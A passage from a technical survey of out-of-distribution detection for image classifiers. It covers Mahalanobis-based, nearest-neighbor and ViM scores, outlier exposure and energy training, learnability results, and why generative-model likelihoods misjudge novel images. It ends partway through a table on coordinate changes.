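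As a result, the score largely tracked the length of the feature vector, rating long vectors as novel and short ones as familiar, whether the images were ID or OOD. This helps explain some surprising failures on synthetic images, such as solid black ones, which produce little activation in the network and therefore have short feature vectors. Müller and Hein used 17 sets of synthetic images and counted a set as failed if the detector missed more than 10% of its images. The Mahalanobis score failed on 10 of the sets with SwinV2 and on 14 with another network.

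Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

Scaling each feature vector to length 1 turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8). After this change, neither network failed on any of the synthetic sets. The change also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. With SwinV2, the 5% of in-distribution images that the detector flagged came from 728 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, up from 634.

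Normalization improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 of 44 ImageNet networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation and regularization. These two models' feature lengths already roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions, so normalization had little to correct.

### Nearest neighbors

The Gaussian model can fail in ways that normalization cannot repair. If the features of a class form a ring, for example, the class mean lies in the empty middle, and the Mahalanobis score treats that empty region as the most familiar place of all. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoided the problem by comparing each input with individual training examples. Their detector works as follows:

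1. Normalize and store the feature vectors of the training examples.
2. Normalize the feature vector of the new input and compute its ordinary distance to each stored vector.
3. Sort the distances and use the $k$-th smallest as the score.

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \hat{h}(x) - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert$$

The $k$-th nearest stored vector is $\hat{h}_{(k)}$. If the distance to it is small, at least $k$ training examples are close by, so the score is a rough measure of density. If $k$ of $n$ stored vectors lie within a distance $r$, the density there is roughly proportional to $k/(n\,r^{m-1})$, where $m$ is the number of features. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on $r$ gives the same decisions as an optimal rule using this estimated density. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID inputs are rare. A real collection of unfamiliar photographs may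 not be spread this way.

Normalization is essential here too. On an ImageNet network, it cut misses by 61 percentage points. ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, so without normalization, two ID vectors could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions. Müller and Hein found that not all networks produce this difference in length, which is a reason not to use length alone as a novelty score.

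### ViM

Distances to class means or training examples ignore the weights that the final layer uses to recognize each class. Wang and colleagues combined the two sources of information in ViM, short for virtual-logit matching:

1. Shift the feature vectors so that the final layer needs no constant terms.
2. Find the $D$ directions that capture the most variation in the training features. Together they form the principal subspace.
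3. For a new input, compute the length $r(x)$ of the part of its feature vector that lies outside this subspace, called the residual.
4. Multiply $r(x)$ by a constant $\alpha$ to get the logit of an imaginary "OOD" class, add it to the real logits and apply softmax.

The probability of the imaginary class is the novelty score. It ranks inputs in the same order as

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha\, r(x) + E(x),$$

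where $E(x)$ is the energy at $T=1$. The constant $\alpha$ makes the average imaginary logit on training data equal to the average maximum logit. If those images have an average maximum logit of 10 and an average residual of 5, $\alpha$ is 2. An input with an energy of −10 and a residual of 5 then scores 0, while one with the same logits but a residual of 8 scores 6.

ViM relies on OOD inputs lying outside the principal subspace or producing weak logits. In the earlier two-feature example, a one-dimensional subspace would run along the first feature. The point (100, 0) would have no residual, although its squared Mahalanobis distance would be 2,500, so ViM could detect it only through the logits. Wang and colleagues saw a milder form of this limitation. Texture images had an average residual of 8.2 and were easy to detect, but plant photographs averaged only 4.7, and two other detectors did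 better than ViM on them.

### Memory, settings and class size

The memory figures below are for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a network with 2,048 features and four bytes per number.

| Detector | Main assumption | Stored data | Memory | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Gaussian classes with the same covariance | class means, one covariance | 25 MB | none |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, and novelty appears where known classes differ | also an overall mean and covariance | 42 MB | none |
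| Mahalanobis++ | Gaussian classes after normalization; length is not needed | class means, one covariance | 25 MB | none |
| Nearest neighbors | ID inputs have many close training examples | all training features | 10.5 GB | $k$ |
| ViM | ID features lie near a flat subspace | 1,000 directions | 8 MB | $D$ |

Nearest-neighbor search can work with much less memory. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features, about 105 MB, with almost no change in detection performance. They also reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, because density depends on $k/n$. Even with all the features stored, an efficient search took 10 milliseconds per image, compared with 36 for their implementation of the Mahalanobis detector.

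The best $k$ varied between datasets. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A poor choice can especially harm small classes. If a class has 20 training examples and $k$ is 50, the fiftieth neighbor of even a typical member must belong to another class, so that member may look novel. ViM is less sensitive to its main setting, $D$. Wang and colleagues found that performance changed little over a wide range of values.

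The Mahalanobis detector also has trouble with small classes, though for a different reason. It could not use a separate covariance for a class with fewer examples than features, because the matrix would have no inverse. Sharing one covariance solves this, but each class still needs its own mean. If the Gaussian model holds and the covariance is known exactly, a new member of a class with $N_k$ training examples has an expected squared distance of

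$$m\left(1+\frac{1}{N_k}\right)$$

from the estimated mean. With 1,024 features, this is about 1,025 for a class with 1,000 examples and 1,126 for a class with 10. The standard deviation is only about 45, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the large class would reject most members of the small one. Lee and colleagues found that their detector held up well when they reduced the whole CIFAR-10 training set, but that experiment doesn't test what happens when a few classes are much smaller than the rest.

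### Which feature spaces suit the Mahalanobis score

The ranking of these detectors can reverse from one network to another. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbors missed 55% of OOD images and the Mahalanobis score missed 87%. On another ResNet-50, with different OOD datasets, Müller and Hein found that nearest neighbors missed 68% and the Mahalanobis score missed 50%.

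Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for an explanation in the features themselves. They compared a range of pretrained vision networks, with ImageNet as the ID data. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to detection, since networks more than ten percentage points apart in accuracy did not necessarily differ in detection. The most useful axes also varied. Ren and colleagues found the signal in the axes with the largest variance, but in one vision transformer, Janiak and colleagues got the best detection mainly from the axes with the smallest variance.

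Two properties of the ID features together tracked performance better:

- **Local intrinsic dimension**, $m_{\text{loc}}$, is the number of directions in which feature vectors vary within a small neighborhood. The estimate comes from how quickly the distance to successive neighbors grows.
- **Within-class spectral slope**, $s$, describes how unevenly features vary around their class means. To calculate it, Janiak and colleagues sorted the variances along the different axes from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope means that most of the variation is in a few directions.

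Networks with a lower product $m_{\text{loc}}|s|$ tended to have fewer misses. The reason is less clear. Janiak and colleagues argue that a low local dimension has to be paired with compact classes. They associate compact classes with a steep slope, but a steeper slope raises the product.

They also used these properties to adjust the features, with a more flexible form of normalization:

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^\beta}$$

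Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. At $\beta=0.5$, feature vectors with lengths of 4 and 16 are rescaled to 2 and 4, so some of the difference in length remains. The best $\beta$ varied with the network and the OOD dataset, and was sometimes negative, which increases differences in length.

To choose $\beta$ without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues calculated $m_{\text{loc}}|s|$ for $\beta$ from −2 to 2 and looked for the clearest peak or trough. For most networks this was a peak, even though a lower product was associated with better detection when they compared networks. They acknowledge that a relationship across networks may not hold within a single network. The product is therefore better understood as a practical indicator than as a cause of good detection.

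Choosing $\beta$ this way reduced misses only slightly. Across 12 networks, misses averaged 37.2% with unchanged features, 36.0% with full normalization and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. On one vision transformer, full normalization raised misses from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen $\beta$ gave 35.8%.

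## Training the network on examples of outliers

Post-hoc detectors depend on how a network happens to respond to unfamiliar inputs, because ordinary training doesn't include any. Training a classifier only on cats and dogs doesn't specifically teach it to give an airplane a low top probability or an unusual feature vector. Engineers can change this by adding outliers to the training data and penalizing the network for confident predictions on them. Most outliers the network receives in use will be of other kinds, so this helps only if the training generalizes to them.

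### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the standard version. It uses labeled ID examples and a collection of outliers, which need no labels. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class $y$ a high probability. The second term, a penalty on each outlier $x'$, is smallest when all $K$ classes have the same probability, $1/K$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1 for text so that classification accuracy would hardly change.

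Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gives an airplane a 95% probability of being a cat. The penalty is $-\tfrac12(\log 0.95 + \log 0.05)$, or about 1.52. It would be about 0.69, the lowest possible value, if each class had a 50% probability. The slope of the penalty with respect to each logit is $p_k - 1/K$, so training pushes the cat logit down and the dog logit up equally hard. After training, the detector uses the maximum softmax probability as before.

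In the original experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues took trained classifiers and briefly trained them further with outliers. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. For the text classifiers, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. The test outliers came from other datasets.

| ID data | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC after exposure |
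|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% |

After training on outliers, the CIFAR-100 detector still had to flag 38.5% of in-distribution images to catch 95% of the outliers, down from 62.7% without this training.

Outlier exposure also helped a model that estimates the probability density of images. Before exposure, the model usually assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs it had trained on, so its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 15.8%. Exposure raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

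The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A sample of 50,000 web images worked almost as well as a larger one. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection barely improved. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an average AUPR of 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and 85.1% with thirty, but further classes added little.

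Training outliers can also be too easy to recognize. When Hendrycks and colleagues made the Wikipedia sentences look more like the in-distribution text, detection in text improved significantly. Without this step, a network could reduce the penalty by learning superficial differences between the two sources. However, giving more weight to difficult outliers made networks slightly worse at detecting simple noise.

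### Energy margins

The exposure penalty depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it leaves the overall level of the energy as arbitrary as ordinary training does. Liu and colleagues proposed a penalty on the energy itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

They add this penalty to the classification loss with a weight of 0.1. The margin $m_{\text{in}}$ is a ceiling for the energy of ID inputs, and the higher margin $m_{\text{out}}$ is a floor for outliers. With margins of −23 and −5, an ID image with an energy of −20 is 3 above its ceiling and adds 9 to the penalty. An outlier with an energy of −11 is 6 below its floor and adds 36. Images on the correct side of their margin add nothing. The paper's list of candidate values swaps the two margins, which looks like a mistake, because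 the penalty would then let the two groups overlap.

Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing the difference between ID and outlier energies, with a single margin. The difference could stabilize, but the energies themselves did not, so training was less stable than with two separate margins.

For CIFAR-10, "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" used the same source of outliers as Hendrycks and colleagues. Energy training missed an average of 3.3% of OOD images, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure and 33% for the energy score without any outlier training. On CIFAR-100, its miss rate was 10.6 percentage points lower than that of outlier exposure.

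### Synthetic outliers

Generating outliers would remove the need to collect them. The simplest way is to add noise to the training images, but when Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, the network quickly learned to recognize the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers. They also tested an earlier method that uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The method is designed to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training on real outliers raised AUROC to 97.2%.

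Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) generates feature vectors instead of images. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, samples improbable points from it, and trains the network to separate them from real features by their energy. Like the Mahalanobis score, it relies on the features being roughly Gaussian.

In the OpenOOD v1.5 tests, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference in near-OOD detection between VOS and the energy score of an ordinary network. AUROC differed by less than 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For far-OOD inputs, VOS ranged from 0.4 points worse to 1.6 points better.

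### An added class

A classifier can also have an explicit class for outliers, such as "neither" for the cat-and-dog classifier. For $K$ known classes, engineers add one more logit and label every training outlier as class $K+1$. They then train the network as an ordinary classifier and use the probability of the extra class as the novelty score.

The most natural fix for a classifier that has no category for OOD inputs, according to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is to add one and train it on examples of outliers. In their experiment, however, this worked only for outliers that resembled those in training. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble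 cups, but did not reliably detect hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Cups and skyscrapers are a very small sample of the things that are neither keyboards nor porcupines, so the experiment shows what happens when the outlier examples are too narrow. It doesn't establish how an added reject class performs with a broad set of examples. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried outlier exposure with a reject class and found it less competitive than outlier exposure with only the ordinary classes.

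### Transfer to unfamiliar outliers

Test outliers must differ from training outliers to show whether detection transfers to new kinds of outliers. Zhang and colleagues kept the two sets of classes separate. They trained their CIFAR networks with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, and their ImageNet-200 network with images from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. They didn't test outlier training on the full ImageNet-1K because it was hard to find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test outliers, and no method that trains with outliers had yet succeeded on that dataset.

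| ID data | Near-OOD AUROC, softmax | Near-OOD AUROC, exposure | Far-OOD AUROC, softmax | Far-OOD AUROC, exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 94.82% | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 88.30% | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 84.84% | 90.13% | 89.02% |

Outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC by eight points on CIFAR-100 but by only 1.5 points on ImageNet-200, where it made far-OOD detection slightly worse. The post-hoc detector ASH reached an AUROC of 93.90% on the same far-OOD images.

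Part of the gain on CIFAR may come from training and test outliers sharing a source. The training outliers came from ImageNet, as did Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The two sets of outliers had different classes, but a network could still do well on Tiny ImageNet by learning how ImageNet photographs differ from CIFAR photographs. On ImageNet-200, the ID images and training outliers both came from ImageNet, so the network could not use this shortcut.

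Other methods that train on outliers performed worse than outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, MCD and UDG had near-OOD AUROCs of 77.1% and 78.0%, both lower than the plain softmax score's. UDG also reduced classification accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found a similar contrast between small and large datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, outlier exposure raised average AUROC across six OOD datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. After exposure, the softmax and energy scores performed equally well.

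For larger images, they used the maximum logit as the score and tried two collections of outliers: photographs of places, and YFCC-15M, about 15 million varied photographs from the web. The results below are for the easier group of unseen classes in each dataset.

| ID data | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, places as outliers | AUROC, YFCC-15M as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
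| Bird species | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Aircraft models | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |

Training on images of places as outliers helped slightly on ImageNet but made new bird species harder to detect, plausibly because a network can tell birds from scenery without learning the details that distinguish one species from another. The YFCC-15M photographs were more varied, but training on them gave worse results on all three datasets.

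Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to how closely the training outliers resemble the test outliers. They measured the distance between the two groups in the feature space of a pretrained network and found that AUROC fell as the distance grew. For CIFAR-10, they also replaced the 300,000 random web images used as outliers with images from YFCC-15M, and detection did not improve.

Training on one kind of outlier can help a network detect very different kinds. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers, its AUROC for detecting icons, including emojis, rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. The classifier already detected icons well, so this is weak evidence that the method helps with harder cases, such as new bird species.

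### The cost in accuracy

Making a network uncertain about outliers can also make it uncertain about familiar objects that look unusual. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one of which was also trained on outliers from the same 597 ImageNet classes that Zhang and colleagues used. Training on outliers improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits.

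They then measured classification accuracy under covariate shift, using images of CIFAR-10 classes that came from other collections or had corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. Exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10%. The cat-and-dog classifier, for example, would detect airplanes better but misclassify more blurred dogs.

The source of the images may again be part of the reason. Among the other collections, STL-10 comes from ImageNet, as does much of CINIC-10. A network that has learned to be uncertain about ImageNet photographs may be uncertain even when they show a class it knows, such as dogs. This would not explain a loss of accuracy on the corrupted images, which are altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

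The effect on ordinary test images is less clear. Li and colleagues report a significant loss of accuracy there too, but Zhang and colleagues, whose training settings Li's group largely followed, found that exposure reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 95.1% to 94.6%, with similarly small losses on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Measuring accuracy only on ordinary test images can therefore miss a much larger loss under covariate shift.

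Wang and colleagues combined accuracy and detection in one measure, which gives credit for accepting correctly labeled inputs and for rejecting OOD inputs that the classifier would have mislabeled. When the softmax score was used for detection, the average of this measure over thresholds fell from 0.661 without outliers to 0.623 after exposure to YFCC-15M. *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-Tuning* (2023) changes three elements of the training procedure to address the trade-off, and reports better combined results for accuracy and detection than four earlier methods.

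### When the likely outliers are known

These results are a reason not to rely on exposure to protect against arbitrary outliers. They matter less when engineers can predict what the network will encounter. Wang and colleagues conclude that exposure is by far the most effective training method when the training outliers closely match the real ones.

For example, if the makers of the cat-and-dog app found that people often upload screenshots and photos of rabbits, they could collect examples of both and use them for outlier exposure or as an added class. Before releasing the new network, they would need to check its accuracy on blurred and poorly lit photos of cats and dogs, since the training might have made those harder to classify.

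A collection of outliers for training is harder to assemble when the outliers keep changing. Li and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where engineers know that a car will encounter unfamiliar things, but those things may be different each time.

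## What can be proved about detecting unknown distributions

Tests on collected outliers can't show how a detector will handle kinds of input nobody has collected. A mathematical proof could cover those inputs too, but only if it assumes something about how they differ from the training data.

### Every score has blind spots

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that almost any detector does no better than chance against some distributions that differ from the ID distribution. This is because a detector reduces each input to one number, so different inputs can share a score. A new distribution can change how often each of those inputs occurs and still produce every score as often as the ID distribution does. Any threshold then flags the same share of inputs from both distributions, so the AUROC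 is 50%.

For example, suppose the ID data consist of four equally common photographs, A, B, C and D. The detector gives A and B a score of 1, and C and D a score of 2. A new distribution that produces only A and C, equally often, has the same distribution of scores as the ID data, so the detector cannot distinguish the two. This would be true even if the detector were built with perfect knowledge of the ID distribution.

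The same failure can occur with inputs that the ID distribution never produces, not only with familiar photographs like A and C, which few people would want a detector to flag. In another example, the ID data are points in a plane with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the detector flags points with low density. The density depends only on the distance from the origin. The new distribution is made by moving each ID point onto a diagonal line without changing that distance, so (0.6, −0.8) becomes about (0.71, 0.71). An ID point has zero probability of landing exactly on the line, so the new distribution is OOD even by the strict definition in OpenOOD v1.5. The density score still has an AUROC of 50%. Distance from the diagonal would separate the two distributions perfectly, but that score would fail to detect other new distributions.

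The theorem applies to detectors that judge one input at a time. Suppose the new distribution instead flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ. Under the ID distribution, a single point with matching signs is not unusual, but ten in a row would have a probability of only about 0.1%. A test on a batch of inputs could therefore detect the change.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that researchers can meaningfully compare detectors only after specifying which OOD distributions matter.

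### What it means for OOD detection to be learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that sees only ID examples can learn to detect OOD inputs. The algorithm $A$ receives a training set $S$ of $n$ labeled ID examples. It chooses a classifier from a set $H$, and each classifier in $H$ can assign an input to a known class or to one extra class for OOD inputs. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

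$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \le \epsilon(n),$$

where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of classifier $h$ on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, which for simplicity can be its error rate. The same algorithm and the same $\epsilon(n)$ must work for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. The algorithm only has to approach the best classifier in $H$, which may itself be poor.

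This is impossible when the two distributions overlap and the share of OOD inputs, $\alpha$, is unknown. Suppose that 20% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs are blurry photographs that look exactly alike, and all other inputs are easy to classify. Accepting the blurry photographs gives an error rate of $0.6\alpha$, and flagging them gives $0.2(1-\alpha)$.

| Share of OOD inputs | Error rate if accepted | Error rate if flagged |
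|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 18% |
| 25% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% |

The better choice depends on $\alpha$, but the ID training data contain no information about it, however many examples there are.

Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that learnability requires:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are the error rates on ID and OOD inputs, and $R^\alpha$ is their weighted average. In the example, a classifier that accepts everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on OOD inputs, so the right side is zero, while the left side is 15% at $\alpha = 25\%$. If every possible pair of distributions is allowed, some pairs overlap, and OOD detection is not learnable for any $H$ with more than one way to divide inputs into ID and OOD.

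OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when the ID and OOD distributions do not overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an unseen part of the ID distribution or an OOD distribution could occupy any of them. Fang and colleagues proved that learning can still be impossible when $H$ has a finite VC dimension, a limit on its flexibility that normally makes ordinary classification learnable.

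Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which OOD detection becomes learnable. For fully connected neural networks, when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images even at CIFAR size, so the result offers little practical reassurance. When there are finitely many possible ID distributions, learnability depends on a compatibility condition between the distributions and the available classifiers. They interpret their theory as support for detecting far-OOD images, which have clearly different classes and styles, and as a reason not to expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

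### How much data, and which assumptions

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition in two ways. One is to let the algorithm know $\alpha$ in advance, which can make detection learnable even when the distributions overlap, though the best possible classifier will still make some errors, such as the 15% in the example above.

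They also distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single sample size that is enough for every pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm keep collecting examples until it has enough, and that number can be larger for more complicated distributions.

This second change makes several negative results positive, but non-overlap alone is not enough. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever some classifier in $H$ makes no errors. In their counterexample, each classifier accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. If ID inputs are spread evenly over that interval and the OOD input is always the same unknown number, a learner cannot tell from any finite set of ID examples which number to flag.

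For non-overlapping distributions in general, they showed that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this limit is 9%. Accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%, so the guarantee could improve on having no detector by at most one percentage point.

The table below shows which further assumptions help. It covers inputs with at least two dimensions.

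| Assumption in addition to non-overlap | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| A known limit on how sharply the ID or OOD density changes | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| A convex ID region | No | No |
| A convex ID region and an ID density | Yes | No |

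If the gap between ID and OOD inputs is larger than $\tau$, the algorithm can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example. It then never accepts an OOD input, and false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the ID region. This is close to the nearest-neighbor detector with $k=1$, except that the threshold comes from the gap. But it may need an enormous number of examples. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 3.9 billion balls of radius 0.1. Real images may occupy a much simpler region, which would require fewer examples.

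A limit on how sharply densities change works in a similar way. If the OOD density is zero throughout the ID region and can rise only gradually outside it, few OOD inputs will be very close to a training example. If the limit applies to the ID density instead, the algorithm can estimate that density and accept inputs where the density is clearly above zero.

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the ID region is convex, the algorithm can safely accept any point that lies between training examples. This approach fails if nearly all ID inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because the smallest convex shape containing a finite sample misses almost all of the edge. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules out this case.

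### Flagging low density

A generative model, which learns to produce data like its training examples, can also estimate the ID density. Some of these models, such as normalizing flows, compute a density for any input, so a detector can flag inputs with low density. If the ID and OOD distributions do not overlap and the model is perfect, the detector makes no errors, because every OOD input has a density of zero.

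Real models can fail badly at detecting unknown distributions. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. When Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath repeated the clothing test, the likelihood score had an AUROC of 9.7%, far worse than chance.

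One explanation is that even the true density may be high in places where samples almost never occur. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian in many dimensions. Suppose an input has 1,000 coordinates, each an independent standard Gaussian. The density is highest at the origin, where it is about $10^{217}$ times the density at a distance of 31.6. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so samples lie near $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$, with about 95% between 30.2 and 33.0. They fall there despite the lower density because there is far more space. A ball of radius 31.6 has $10^{1000}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 3.16.

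The region that contains almost all samples is called the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick's group proposed flagging inputs that fall outside it. In its single-input form, the score is

$$S(x) = \big|-\log p(x) - \hat{H}\big|,$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p$ on the training data. In the Gaussian example, this flags the origin along with any other point whose distance is far from 31.6. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also started from the difference between the typical set and the high-density region, and proposed another test.

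The typical set is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Li and colleagues note that one could check a sample's average coordinate instead of its distance from the origin. This average is usually close to 0, so the origin would look typical. The point (1, 1, …, 1) is at exactly the typical distance, but its average coordinate is more than 31 standard deviations from 0. The typicality score also depends only on the density, so it cannot detect the points on the diagonal line any better than the density can.

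Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that the models are wrong. CIFAR-10's true distribution would presumably never produce a house number, so its density there should be zero. They acknowledge that this assumption is untestable, but they show how small the models' error could be. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and only 100 OOD images. If a model shifts 0.01% of its total probability from the ID images to the OOD images, spread evenly, each OOD image becomes slightly more probable than each ID image. The model would generate an OOD image only about once in 10,000 samples, and its average log probability on ID images would barely change, from −13.8155 to −13.8156.

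The OOD images plausibly form a small group, because there are fewer ways to arrange pixels into a smooth picture than a textured one. Images of house numbers and digits tend to be smoother than the photographs or images of clothing the models were trained on.

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson identified one way such errors can arise. The flows they studied learned correlations between nearby pixels, which many kinds of image share, more than the content of the training images. Newer generative models can have similar trouble. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting texture images as out-of-distribution. It could often reconstruct them accurately after noise was added, despite never having trained on them.

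A typicality test can detect OOD images with unusually high likelihoods whether those likelihoods come from the true density or from a model's error, so its success does not settle which is at fault. But Nalisnick's group also found that detection on the same pairs of datasets varied drastically between generative models. The true distributions did not change, so the models must account for that variation.

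### Why a better density can detect worse

Even the correct density can be a poor OOD score when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. Li and colleagues consider ID data from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. They model the ID data as $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$ and flag inputs with low density under the model. Setting $\mu=0$ gives the true ID distribution, but detection improves as $\mu$ moves toward minus infinity. The last column below shows what happens if the OOD data come from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ instead.

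| Mean of the model, $\mu$ | AUROC, OOD mean of 2 | AUROC, OOD mean of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| −1 | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| −3 | 92.1% | 8.1% |

The true density is the same at −2 and 2, so using it as a score ranks them as equally novel. When OOD inputs have a mean of 2, this score ignores the fact that a low value is more likely to be ID than a high one. The model centered at −3 ranks inputs much better because its density decreases as values rise across almost all the data. This model fails if the OOD inputs are on the other side.

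Whether an input is OOD depends on the ratio of the two densities. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, r(x)}{\alpha\, r(x) + 1-\alpha}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}.$$

Suppose ID and OOD data both follow normal distributions with variance 1, with means of 0 and 2. The ratio of OOD density to ID density is then $e^{2x-2}$, which rises with $x$. Ranking inputs by this ratio gives the highest possible AUROC, about 92.1%. Ranking them by how low their ID density is gives the same order only in special cases, such as when the OOD density is constant.

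Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath showed the same effect with images. They treated a normalizing flow as the true source of the ID data. They then trained a second flow on 40,000 of its samples and stopped the training early. The second flow modeled the data less accurately, but it detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the true density.

### Coordinates

Density also depends on how the data are represented. It measures probability per unit of length or volume, so stretching part of a scale lowers the density there. For a reversible change from $x$ to $y$, the new density is

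$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|dy/dx|}.$$

Suppose $x$ is a brightness between 0 and 1, with an ID density of $2x$ and an OOD density of 1. Another program might store the same brightness as $y=x^4$.

| Brightness $x$ | ID density using $x$ | ID density using $y$ | OOD/ID ratio using either |
|---|---|---|---|
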